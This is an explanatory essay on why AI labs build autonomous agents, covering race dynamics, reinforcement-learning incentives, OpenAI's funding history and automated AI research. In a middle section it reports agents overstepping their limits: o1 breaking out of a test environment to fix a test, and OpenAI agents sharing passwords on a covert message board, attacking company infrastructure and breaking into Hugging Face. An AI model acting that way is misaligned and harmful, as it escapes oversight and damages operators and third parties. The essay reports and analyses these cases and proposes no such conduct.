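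The Chinese objection is a good one against freezing both countries where they are, but a slowdown needn't do that. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and only the leader waits. But few Americans would accept those terms. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, and he presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. His proposal is designed to avoid having the United States wait while China catches up, although that arrangement would answer the objection.

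*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, which is plausible if both the US and China come to fear disaster more than defeat. That doesn't seem to have happened yet. In October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although Amodei credits the White House with steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

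Rivalry explains the labs' speed much better than it explains their choice to build agents. If question-answering systems had been the most valuable kind of AI, companies and countries would have raced to build those. A full explanation therefore also needs a reason why agents are more valuable than other kinds of AI.

### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tool AIs because agents are more useful and better at learning. Gwern used "tool AI" to mean a system that only computes answers, leaving people to approve and carry out every action. Many people hoped such a system could provide the benefits of superintelligence without the danger.

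Work slows down when people have to review an AI system's output or carry out its advice. A company that lets the system act directly should therefore outperform one that doesn't, at least where mistakes do little damage. This competition between customers adds to the labs' own commercial reason for wanting less human involvement.

Gwern concluded that a system that learns to choose its actions well will become more intelligent than one that can't. These actions include choosing what to look at, which examples to train on, how long to think about a problem, and how to design the next network. For example, suppose a system has to find the lowest of 1,024 temperatures at which an alloy melts. If it chooses its own tests, it can try the middle temperature, discard half the range, and repeat, finishing after 10 tests. If it has to learn from tests at random temperatures, it will need about 1,500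 on average before it can be sure.

Judging by the next few years, Gwern seems to have been wrong about where most of the intelligence would come from at first, but right that people wouldn't leave AI as a tool. GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT got most of their ability from predicting a fixed collection of text that they had no part in choosing, and nobody needed to train an agent to get a very capable system. But people quickly tried to turn these predictors into agents. OpenAI began letting outside programmers use GPT-3 in June 2020, and within weeks someone had connected it to a command line. The training text was written by people pursuing goals, so a model that predicts it well can also write plans.

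### What training on checkable tasks rewards

After a model has learned from text, labs now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, especially on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In one common method, the model attempts a task several times, say eight, and each attempt is a sequence of reasoning and commands. If two attempts pass, scoring 1, and six fail, scoring 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes every step in the passing attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above average, and every step in the failing attempts less likely, because they scored 0.25 below it.

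Suppose half the model's attempts include running the program and fixing whatever breaks, and 60% of these pass, compared with 20% of attempts that submit the first draft. The average is 40%, so training will on balance encourage checking and discourage submitting first drafts. After many rounds, the model checks its work nearly every time. On harder problems, successful attempts usually need more steps, so the model learns to keep going for longer even though training doesn't directly reward length or persistence.

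*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, generalizes from this sort of training, claiming that AIs become more driven as developers make them more effective, and that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them. Its examples include OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test.

In a more alarming case in 2026, according to Clark, an OpenAI agent discovered that it could write files to a system the company used for storing software, and left a note there for other agents. The agents then used the system as a message board to share passwords and techniques, and attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. They later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Clark stresses that they were doing whatever helped them complete their tasks and never decided to betray anyone.

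Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, so training can produce more initiative than a lab intends. But OpenAI was already training agents to persist at difficult tasks, so the incident doesn't show that a lab that wanted only a question-answering system would have built an agent by accident. *Aren't AIs just tools?* itself adds that labs are trying to make AIs agentic because it makes business sense, so it is hard to know what would have happened if they hadn't tried.

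Training on very long tasks also takes deliberate effort. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of including a success. When all eight fail, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. Labs therefore need long series of gradually harder tasks, which other companies sell. Labelbox, for example, advertises reinforcement-learning tasks and environments to AI developers on the page for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

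The pressure is also much stronger in some fields than in others. Checkable rewards give labs a technical reason to build agents that program for days, but much less reason to build agents that run a hospital. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis expects this kind of training to bring progress in AI research, hacking, mathematics and whatever tasks developers build environments for. He doubts that even unlimited progress in these areas would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

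### Proposals for AI that doesn't act

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative in 2019 called "comprehensive AI services". He expected general intelligence to come from a large collection of systems, each with a limited job and budget and a definite end. To develop a drug, one service might search the literature, another predict which molecules bind to a protein, and a third plan the tests. Other services would design new services, so the collection could improve and cover any task without any agent pursuing long-term goals.

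Drexler didn't deny that people could build dangerous agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as assuming that concerns about agents are important. The post objects that if people can build safe, general systems out of tools, they can probably use the same methods to build unsafe agents. Drexler can reply that a world with strong services would be better able to defend itself.

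His forecast has come partly true. OpenAI gave its thousands of Navier–Stokes agents one mathematical job with a clear end, which is close to a service. But labs mostly use copies of one general model for all jobs. The Hugging Face incident also counts against the idea that limited jobs keep systems safe. The agents in that incident had separate tasks but still became what Amodei calls a "fanatically devoted collective" and attacked targets unrelated to their work.

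In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a stricter separation between explaining the world and acting in it. Their "Scientist AI" would only explain. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human scientists or act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

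A guardrail would have to be very accurate to be commercially viable. If it wrongly blocked one harmless action in 200, an agent taking 1,000 actions per job would stop about five times to wait for a person. A Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. Anyone with access could add a scaffold that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and carries out the answers. Keeping the system non-agentic therefore depends on who controls it as well as how it works.

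The 2025 paper is a proposal, and later evidence is mixed. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face support its warning that current training methods can produce agents with goals nobody chose. Its claim that science can do without agents is harder to defend after Navier–Stokes, though AlphaFold remains a good example of what a purely predictive system can do.

### Who started the race, and what "inevitable" leaves out

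Both games start with two existing labs. DeepMind's founders had no comparable rival in 2010, so rivalry can't explain why they started. OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google, and Anthropic's had lost confidence in OpenAI, but people with either worry would have had little reason to found a lab unless they thought superintelligence was very important. Rivalry better explains why labs can't easily stop, and why companies with no particular beliefs about superintelligence join in once there is money to be made.

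The technical argument has a similar weakness because it treats the labs' actions as things that happen to them. Pachocki wrote that AI is grown more than designed. The Huxiu commentary replies that this turns engineers into gardeners, who are only partly responsible for what grows. Even if people don't understand what happens inside the network, they write the rule that training optimizes, select the data, approve the computing budget, and decide when to stop training and release the model.

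Many of a lab's decisions affect autonomy directly. A lab could subtract a little reward for every action, which would favour short solutions, or reward a model for stopping to ask when an instruction is unclear. It could sell an agent that waits for approval before changing anything outside its own files. According to Clark, Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI kept training the model behind the message board instead of returning to a version from before the break-in. Clark, who works for a rival, cautioned that he had no inside information and urged OpenAI to explain what it did. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI chose to keep training that model, and reinforcement learning did not require it to.

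How much to fund each approach is also a choice. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build a Scientist AI, started with about $30 million in donations. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. Non-agentic AI may be less capable for technical reasons, but comparing projects with such unequal funding can't establish that.

Someone who believes agents are inevitable can accept all this and still argue that a lab which chose differently would lose customers to one that didn't. Karpf answers that regulation changes which choices make money, and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. How well regulation could work depends partly on how many companies can build the systems. If each company independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back would be 66% with four companies and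 12% with twenty.

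## Which came first, the aim of building agents or the money?

The four explanations imply different timelines. If labs build agents because businesses will pay for finished work, the research should have started when customers appeared or shortly before, and followed the market afterwards. If the root cause is scientific ambition or a belief about superintelligence, people should have been building agents for years without customers. If it is rivalry, most labs should have started soon after a competitor succeeded.

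A company that started work on agents early may still have done so for profit, just as a drug company may spend ten years on a medicine purely for the money. Early work counts against the profit motive mainly when the people doing it gave up a chance to get rich, or when investors looked at it and saw nothing worth buying, and both happened at OpenAI.

These are the main projects, along with GPT-3, which marks the turn to language models.

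| Date | System | Aim | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | DeepMind's Atari agent | Learn several games from the screen | Start-up investors |
| December 2016 | OpenAI's Universe | Train one agent on any computer task | Donors, plus cheap computing |
| August 2017 | OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, one against one | Beat the best players | Donors, plus cheap computing |
| April 2019 | OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, five against five | Beat the world champions | Donors and first investors |
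| June 2020 | GPT-3 (not an agent) | Predict text | Microsoft and other investors |
| December 2021 | OpenAI's WebGPT | Search the web to answer questions | Microsoft and other investors |
| March 2023 | Auto-GPT, by an independent developer | Pursue any goal by calling GPT-4 repeatedly | Users, who bought the tokens |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's "computer use" | Operate a computer through its screen | Investors and customers |
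| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Do errands on websites | Investors and subscribers |
| From February 2025 | Claude Code, then Codex | Write and repair software | Investors and, increasingly, customers |

### Agents with nobody to sell them to

DeepMind's Atari program learned to play seven video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score, gradually finding which joystick moves led to more points. The same method worked across games without anyone programming in the rules, so the program was a small version of Legg and Hutter's agent that succeeds in many environments. Nobody would pay for a program that plays Breakout. But DeepMind was a start-up that its investors could hope to sell, and Google bought it the following month, so its founders were not giving up money to do this research.

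OpenAI's early work is better evidence, because its founders set it up as a nonprofit, which can't distribute profits. In June 2016, six months after its launch, OpenAI published a list of technical goals. One was to build an agent that could "perform a complex task specified by language" and ask for clarification if the task was ambiguous. That is a fair description of Claude Code, which was released almost nine years later. OpenAI noted that promising algorithms existed for answering questions and for translation, but not for holding a conversation or following complex instructions.

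OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a more ambitious project that December, software that let an agent see a computer's screen and operate a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted to use it to train one agent on "any task a human can complete with a computer". Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that its most important product would be general-purpose algorithms, which could then help with robotics, language "and whatever else". Clark (2016), then at OpenAI, wrote in *Import AI* that the effort OpenAI had put into Universe suggested that environments and computation, rather than fixed datasets, were a new area of strategic competition. The labs did eventually compete for environments, after several years of competing for text.

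Donors paid for most of this. Musk gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to AP's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, far short of the $1 billion it had announced at its launch.

Cloud companies had commercial reasons for supplying computing at a steep discount. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that Amazon provided $50 million of computing for $10 million. Altman then negotiated what he called a "compute donation" from Microsoft, worth $50 million over three years. In an August 2016 slide deck, Microsoft mentioned a "halo effect" for its new computing service. So businesses were helping to fund agents from early on, but for publicity, because the agents did no work that anyone needed.

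Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, and OpenAI began with a simpler one-on-one version. In a June 2017 email update to Musk, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever called self-play "a key path to AGI". In self-play, an agent competes against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does and the game never gets too easy or hopelessly hard. Sutskever thought this would push agents to become more intelligent "without bound".

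Self-play needed a lot of computing power. Every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and Sutskever expected the five-player game to need experiments at least ten times as large. In July he asked to expand OpenAI's graphics processors from 600 to 5,000. The hardware would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He also estimated that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, and thought that in as little as four years there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment.

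Neither message, as published, mentions customers. Both went to Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, who was worried about Google and didn't need sales projections, so Sutskever would probably have left out any commercial hopes. But in January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay, which implies that many who stayed could have earned more elsewhere.

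### How the Dota project led to a for-profit company

Much of this record is public because Musk sued. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had filed too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on anyone's motives. Musk has said he will appeal.

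Altman and Sutskever both testified that the Dota project led to the search for capital. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Altman saying that "immediately after the Dota win" in August 2017, Musk told him they had to find "way more capital". Sutskever told jurors that the win started the discussion about creating a for-profit company. "To make progress in AI, you need a big computer," he explained. Altman, as a defendant, had good reason to describe the move to a for-profit as a technical necessity. Sutskever's agreement is stronger evidence because he had voted to fire Altman in 2023, although he had also helped to plan the for-profit.

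They were slightly wrong about the order. On 13 July, four weeks before the win, Brockman told Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis that he, Sutskever and Musk now doubted whether a nonprofit was still the right structure. On 21 July he wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit AI and hardware company in 2018. Musk's message on the night of the win, "This is the triggering event", makes more sense as a decision to carry out a plan they had already discussed. But the computing bill was already growing in June, and Dota was a large part of it. The agents therefore created the need for money, the reverse of the simplest commercial explanation.

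The negotiations failed in September because Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. He left OpenAI the next February. By December 2018 he gave it no chance of mattering against Google, and warned his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of what they put in. In 2025 it replaced this with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that investors' profits are no longer capped. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) valued the nonprofit's remaining share at about $130 billion.

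Whether OpenAI needed a for-profit is harder to settle. Altman testified that OpenAI could not have raised enough money any other way, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Musk's lawyer replied that Stanford, a nonprofit, had recently raised more than $3 billion in a year. But Stanford can ask generations of wealthy graduates, and OpenAI had little success with donors. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complained that he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who "didn't even stop by office", and predicted that anyone who saw the $10 billion figure would "run to the hills". Two months later, Brockman reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

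Yet the same November notes weaken the claim that OpenAI urgently needed money. Brockman estimated that OpenAI could need at most $150 million for 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The founders were preparing for costs they expected in later years, and they had personal reasons to like the solution.

Brockman's journal is the best-known evidence of those reasons. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in 2017, as quoted by Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's reporter took the line down as a statement that the plan would take him to $1 billion. Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, that the mission had always come first for him, and that the entries were expressions of frustration. A private journal is better evidence than testimony from a defendant, so it's hard to believe that money didn't matter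 to him. But the journal isn't entirely cynical either. He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and that he couldn't promise to keep it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit with a public mission.)

An email that Brockman and Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman that September is at least as revealing. They admitted letting "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and said this was why they hadn't objected when Musk asked for so much control over a company that might build AGI. They were confessing to the people whose trust they wanted to keep, so they are unlikely to have invented this outright.

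All of this concerns who would own OpenAI and is much weaker evidence of why it built agents. Brockman could have become just as rich from shares in a company that sold translation software. The published evidence that he was interested in getting rich also dates from more than a year after OpenAI announced its goal of building an agent that follows instructions. He may have had the same thoughts earlier. Any diary entries recording them might not have been published, because Musk's lawyers had most use for entries from the months when the founders were arguing about the company's structure.

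A better argument that money affected the early agents is that they made good demonstrations. In February 2016 Musk wanted a significant result within nine months "to show that we are for real" and attract talented people. Brockman's November 2017 notes include the hypothesis "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world", meaning that fundraising would be much easier once OpenAI had a robot hand that could handle objects and a team of agents that could win at Dota. Dota suited this purpose well because millions of people already watched it. OpenAI had no customers, but it did have to impress donors and recruits, and an agent beating a champion on stage impresses people more than a small gain in translation accuracy.

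### Why Microsoft paid for language models instead

Microsoft turned down an early chance to fund agents on a large scale. In June 2017 Musk asked its chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers to train the Dota system. Altman followed in August, promising "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". GeekWire reports that Jason Zander, an executive in Microsoft's cloud business, liked the publicity but refused to "take a complete bath" for it. OpenAI went to Google for computing power.

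The two companies tried again in January 2018. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all in on OpenAI now*, Microsoft's Xbox division was interested in using reinforcement learning in games, but wouldn't cover the extra $35 million to $50 million of computing that OpenAI wanted. Nadella complained that Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from the work. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suggested working on AI that extends human intellect instead of beating people at games, but sensed little enthusiasm. He suspected the Dota project reflected Musk's wish to show how dangerous AI could be.

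Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Nadella and Gates in a June 2019 email that he had been "highly dismissive" while AI labs competed over which system could perform "the most impressive game-playing stunt" (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). He "got very, very worried" after the labs used the infrastructure they had built for games to train language models and Microsoft couldn't keep up. Microsoft took about six months to reproduce BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, even though Google had published the design. By then Google was using similar models to improve its search engine.

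The formal request to Microsoft's board that month made the same case. GeekWire reports that Scott warned of Google's lead and wanted a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer demanding enough that Microsoft would learn what kind of computers it had to build. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected the money to come mainly from OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud. Gates preferred that Microsoft build its own AI. The board approved $1 billion, and Nadella later testified that OpenAI's work on large language models had persuaded him and Scott.

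Microsoft had plenty of money and was looking for profit, yet it examined OpenAI's agents twice and declined, then invested when OpenAI offered something else. This is strong evidence that commercial demand didn't produce the early agents. It is also good evidence for rivalry, since Scott worried about falling behind Google. Microsoft may still have seen a future in agents, because its refusals show only that it wouldn't pay that much for a game.

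The dates don't quite support the idea that Microsoft's money ended OpenAI's work on agents. In December 2018, seven months before the investment, Altman told Musk that OpenAI would hold one last Dota tournament and then "call model-free RL complete", meaning the kind of reinforcement learning it had used. A few people would then try a different kind on the simpler game. In the same email he reported fast progress on language and hoped for "a good dialogue bot" the next year. He was already negotiating to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft, so its preferences may have influenced him, but the research was reason enough. OpenAI later gave up robotics too. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led that work, said the company had found its focus in areas such as GPT-3, and Supply Chain 247 attributes the change to how much more data was available there.

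DeepMind kept building agents while OpenAI, which needed outside money and had a promising alternative, mostly stopped. DeepMind's founders saw intelligence as successful action, and Google funded the lab. Its agents reached the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019 and beat a human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari test in 2020. Gato, its general agent, followed in 2022. None of these agents was a product.

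Once OpenAI had investors, their wishes mattered more. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". GeekWire reports that in 2022 the most-cited goal inside the company was $100 million of revenue. Mira Murati, then a vice president, testified that Altman had told her the goal was important for keeping Microsoft's investment. A revenue target can change what a lab works on even if nobody there has changed their mind about AGI.

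### What revived the work on agents

The projects of 2016 had a technical problem that language models later solved. If booking a flight takes ten correct actions in a row, and there are 20 plausible things to click or type at each step, an agent that starts by acting at random will succeed about once in 10 trillion attempts. Most websites give no reward until the booking goes through, so training would practically never get started. Dota avoided the problem because a player earns small rewards throughout the game and, in self-play, one side always wins.

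A language model has been trained on many instructions for booking flights. If it picks the right action 80% of the time, it completes a ten-action booking in about 11% of attempts, so a batch of eight attempts has a 60% chance of including at least one success that training can reinforce. OpenAI needed something like GPT-3 before it could achieve Universe's goal, although nobody there seems to have planned the work in that order.

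The first attempts to turn language models into agents, in 2020, came well before there was a market for them. OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links and collect quotations, came out in December 2021, when the company's revenue target for the next year was only $100 million. By the time Auto-GPT appeared in March 2023, soon after GPT-4, there was clear demand for agents but there were no reliable ones. Auto-GPT attracted huge interest online but rarely finished anything difficult, because it tended to lose track of its goal or repeat itself.

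Reliability improved after labs began applying large-scale reinforcement learning to language models, as OpenAI did with its model o1 in September 2024. Within months, OpenAI released Operator. Like Universe's agents, it worked from images of a screen and used a virtual mouse and keyboard, but OpenAI now included it in a $200-a-month subscription. Claude Code came out a month later, and most of the revenue from agents came after that.

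The same broad aim therefore appears in OpenAI's goals of 2016, in its Charter of 2018, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous" while the company was turning toward language, and in its products of 2025. This continuity favours the scientific and belief-based explanations of why the work on agents began, but it is much weaker evidence about why that work resumed. By 2023 OpenAI had paying customers, an investor that had committed billions of dollars, and rivals with similar models. A lab that cared only about profit would also have resumed work on agents at about the same time, once the technology was nearly good enough to sell.

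Rising costs have also widened the group of people whose money a founder needs. Sutskever's request for 5,000 processors and a year's running costs came to about $18 million, which a few worried billionaires could have covered. A frontier lab can now spend that much on computing within hours. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that AI was once too risky to attract ordinary investors and has now become "traditional investment in something we know works". A founder today may want agents for the same reasons Sutskever gave in 2017, but to build them at the frontier would have to persuade many investors or customers who want them for other reasons.

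## Why labs want agents that do AI research

Customers buy agents to write software, check contracts and process claims. Very few would buy an automated AI researcher, an agent or team of agents that can carry out AI research projects largely by itself. Its main user is the lab that builds it, which wants help making the next model. Customer sales therefore can't directly explain why labs build one, and a lab's reasons for doing so are better evidence of its motives than its reasons for selling a programming agent.

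An automated researcher is useful to a lab mainly because it makes research faster. Saving on wages, customers' usual reason for wanting agents, matters less. Epoch AI, using figures from The Information, put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion. Of that, $4.1 billion went to computing for research and about $2.7 billion to computing for customers, leaving $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. Even if Anthropic had replaced its whole staff at no cost, it would have saved at most 30% of its spending.

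### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set targets of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI declared the first target met in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. It uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

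By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so four agents that each run for six hours during a researcher's eight-hour day add up to three agent-workdays. Until June, agents had logged fewer workdays than people. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this ratio as more than three days of research output for every human day, but the figure measures how long agents ran, including time spent on failed attempts, rather than how much they produced.

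OpenAI also tracks how much its researchers' agents would cost at the prices outside customers pay. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. In a November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI put the October median at $2,400. That is two doublings in about two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

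The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of tokens a day at list prices, which is more than one of Anthropic's heavy business users spends in a month. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. Researchers don't pay for the tokens, so they probably waste some, and the computing costs OpenAI less than the list price. But when capacity is short, OpenAI can't sell the tokens its researchers use, so the list price is a reasonable measure of what it gives up.

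OpenAI estimates how often its agents succeed by having an AI classifier judge real sessions. It leaves out sessions with unclear outcomes and sorts the rest by how long a person would probably have needed. According to the November update, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Longer tasks need more supervision. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

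These results are hard to reconcile with an intern that handles tasks of a few days. OpenAI can answer that its definition allows for human direction, and that human interns need help too. But OpenAI chose and defined the target and judged its own results, so outsiders can't conclude much from its meeting the deadline.

Agents do very little of the planning. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every category grew between January and August, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text agents produced. Measuring by text slightly understates planning, because a researcher can abandon a project in one sentence, while the code for it may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI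 also says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

A decline in requests for help is perhaps more convincing than any of these measures, because researchers had no reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless they were getting it somewhere else. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal help channel also fell, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people.

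### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's figures are larger and harder to interpret. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites the company's October securities filing, which says that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave figures of more than 80% for May and eight times for the second quarter, though it may have counted code differently.

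Lines of code are a poor measure of work. If Claude wrote 90% of 45 times as much code, the remaining 10% would be about 4.5 times what engineers contributed in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of the code. Engineers who mostly direct and review agents are surely not typing four times as much as before. The remainder is this large partly because it includes code generated by ordinary software. Anthropic itself said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was four times as much, and the company thought even that was somewhat too high.

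One reason a huge increase in code produces a modest increase in progress is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If writing code took half of a lab's time and became 45 times faster, the lab would move only about twice as fast, because the other half of its work would take as long as before. Anthropic already has this problem, since people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Mowshowitz also inferred roughly a twofold speedup from METR's October assessment of the company.

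In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings and may have overstated Claude's role. But if the same kind of rater judged both months, that bias can't easily explain so large an increase.

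Another of Anthropic's studies tested research judgement more directly. Staff collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

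### The objection that these are ordinary tools

Programmers have used software to write better software since the first compilers, and engineers design new chips on computers that run on old ones. A sceptic can say that the labs have simply given their staff a better tool and attached an exciting name to it. One commenter on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus mocked Anthropic's essay for treating a rising number of lines of code as an argument for recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that a number of companies took advantage of that term's sudden prominence.

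OpenAI's own data partly support the sceptic's view. According to the company, median use of Codex among active users in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, the largest increase of any department. But use also rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department, neither of which develops AI. Rapid growth in use therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI's researchers are close to designing their own successors.

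Amdahl's law gives a more precise way to distinguish a one-time speedup from recursive self-improvement. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than 10 times faster, however good the agents become. Under recursive self-improvement, the human share would keep shrinking, so the limit would keep rising. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, a conservative reading of the company's evidence implies "compounding acceleration". This doesn't follow, because a company whose engineers each direct ten times as much work is faster than before but won't keep accelerating unless they can later direct a hundred times as much.

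Anthropic argues more convincingly that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at that kind of work. If Anthropic is right, only a small part of AI research requires people, and agents could do most of it. The company also points out that models have learned other skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny, and may learn research taste too.

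The objection is mostly right about what the labs have now, but less convincing about what they want. OpenAI committed itself to automating research when it announced its targets in autumn 2025, before programming agents had changed how most of its researchers worked. At the start of 2026, its median researcher still made only modest use of them.

### Five reasons for automating research

OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced intelligence cheaper, so that more people can benefit from it. One of Anthropic's tests gives some idea of how this could happen. The company gives each new model the code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four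 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so real training runs wouldn't speed up nearly as much.

A lab with no interest in superintelligence would want to cut the cost of serving customers as much as any other lab. If serving customers made up half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing bill in the third quarter, cutting that cost by a fifth would save about $1 billion a quarter, which Anthropic could keep or pass on to customers.

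Both labs also expect automated AI research to lead to discoveries in other sciences. Anthropic thinks the necessary skills would transfer, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects self-improving AI to be "at the very core of future scientific discovery". But he also writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but isn't prioritizing this, because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. He published this within days of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, when mathematics was bringing the company worldwide attention. A lab that mainly wanted theorems would probably have prioritized mathematics, though it might also accept fewer theorems now to build a system that finds many more later.

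Pachocki puts more weight on alignment. Labs can't reliably predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, and he doubts that anyone will soon find a satisfactory theory of this without more powerful AI. He adds that the main practical advances in alignment came with general advances in AI. For example, people could monitor a model's written reasoning only once models reasoned in writing. He therefore wants labs to apply automated research to alignment as it becomes available.

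Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them with

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the humans would have reached 64.6 points and the agents 79.4. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings with each other. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

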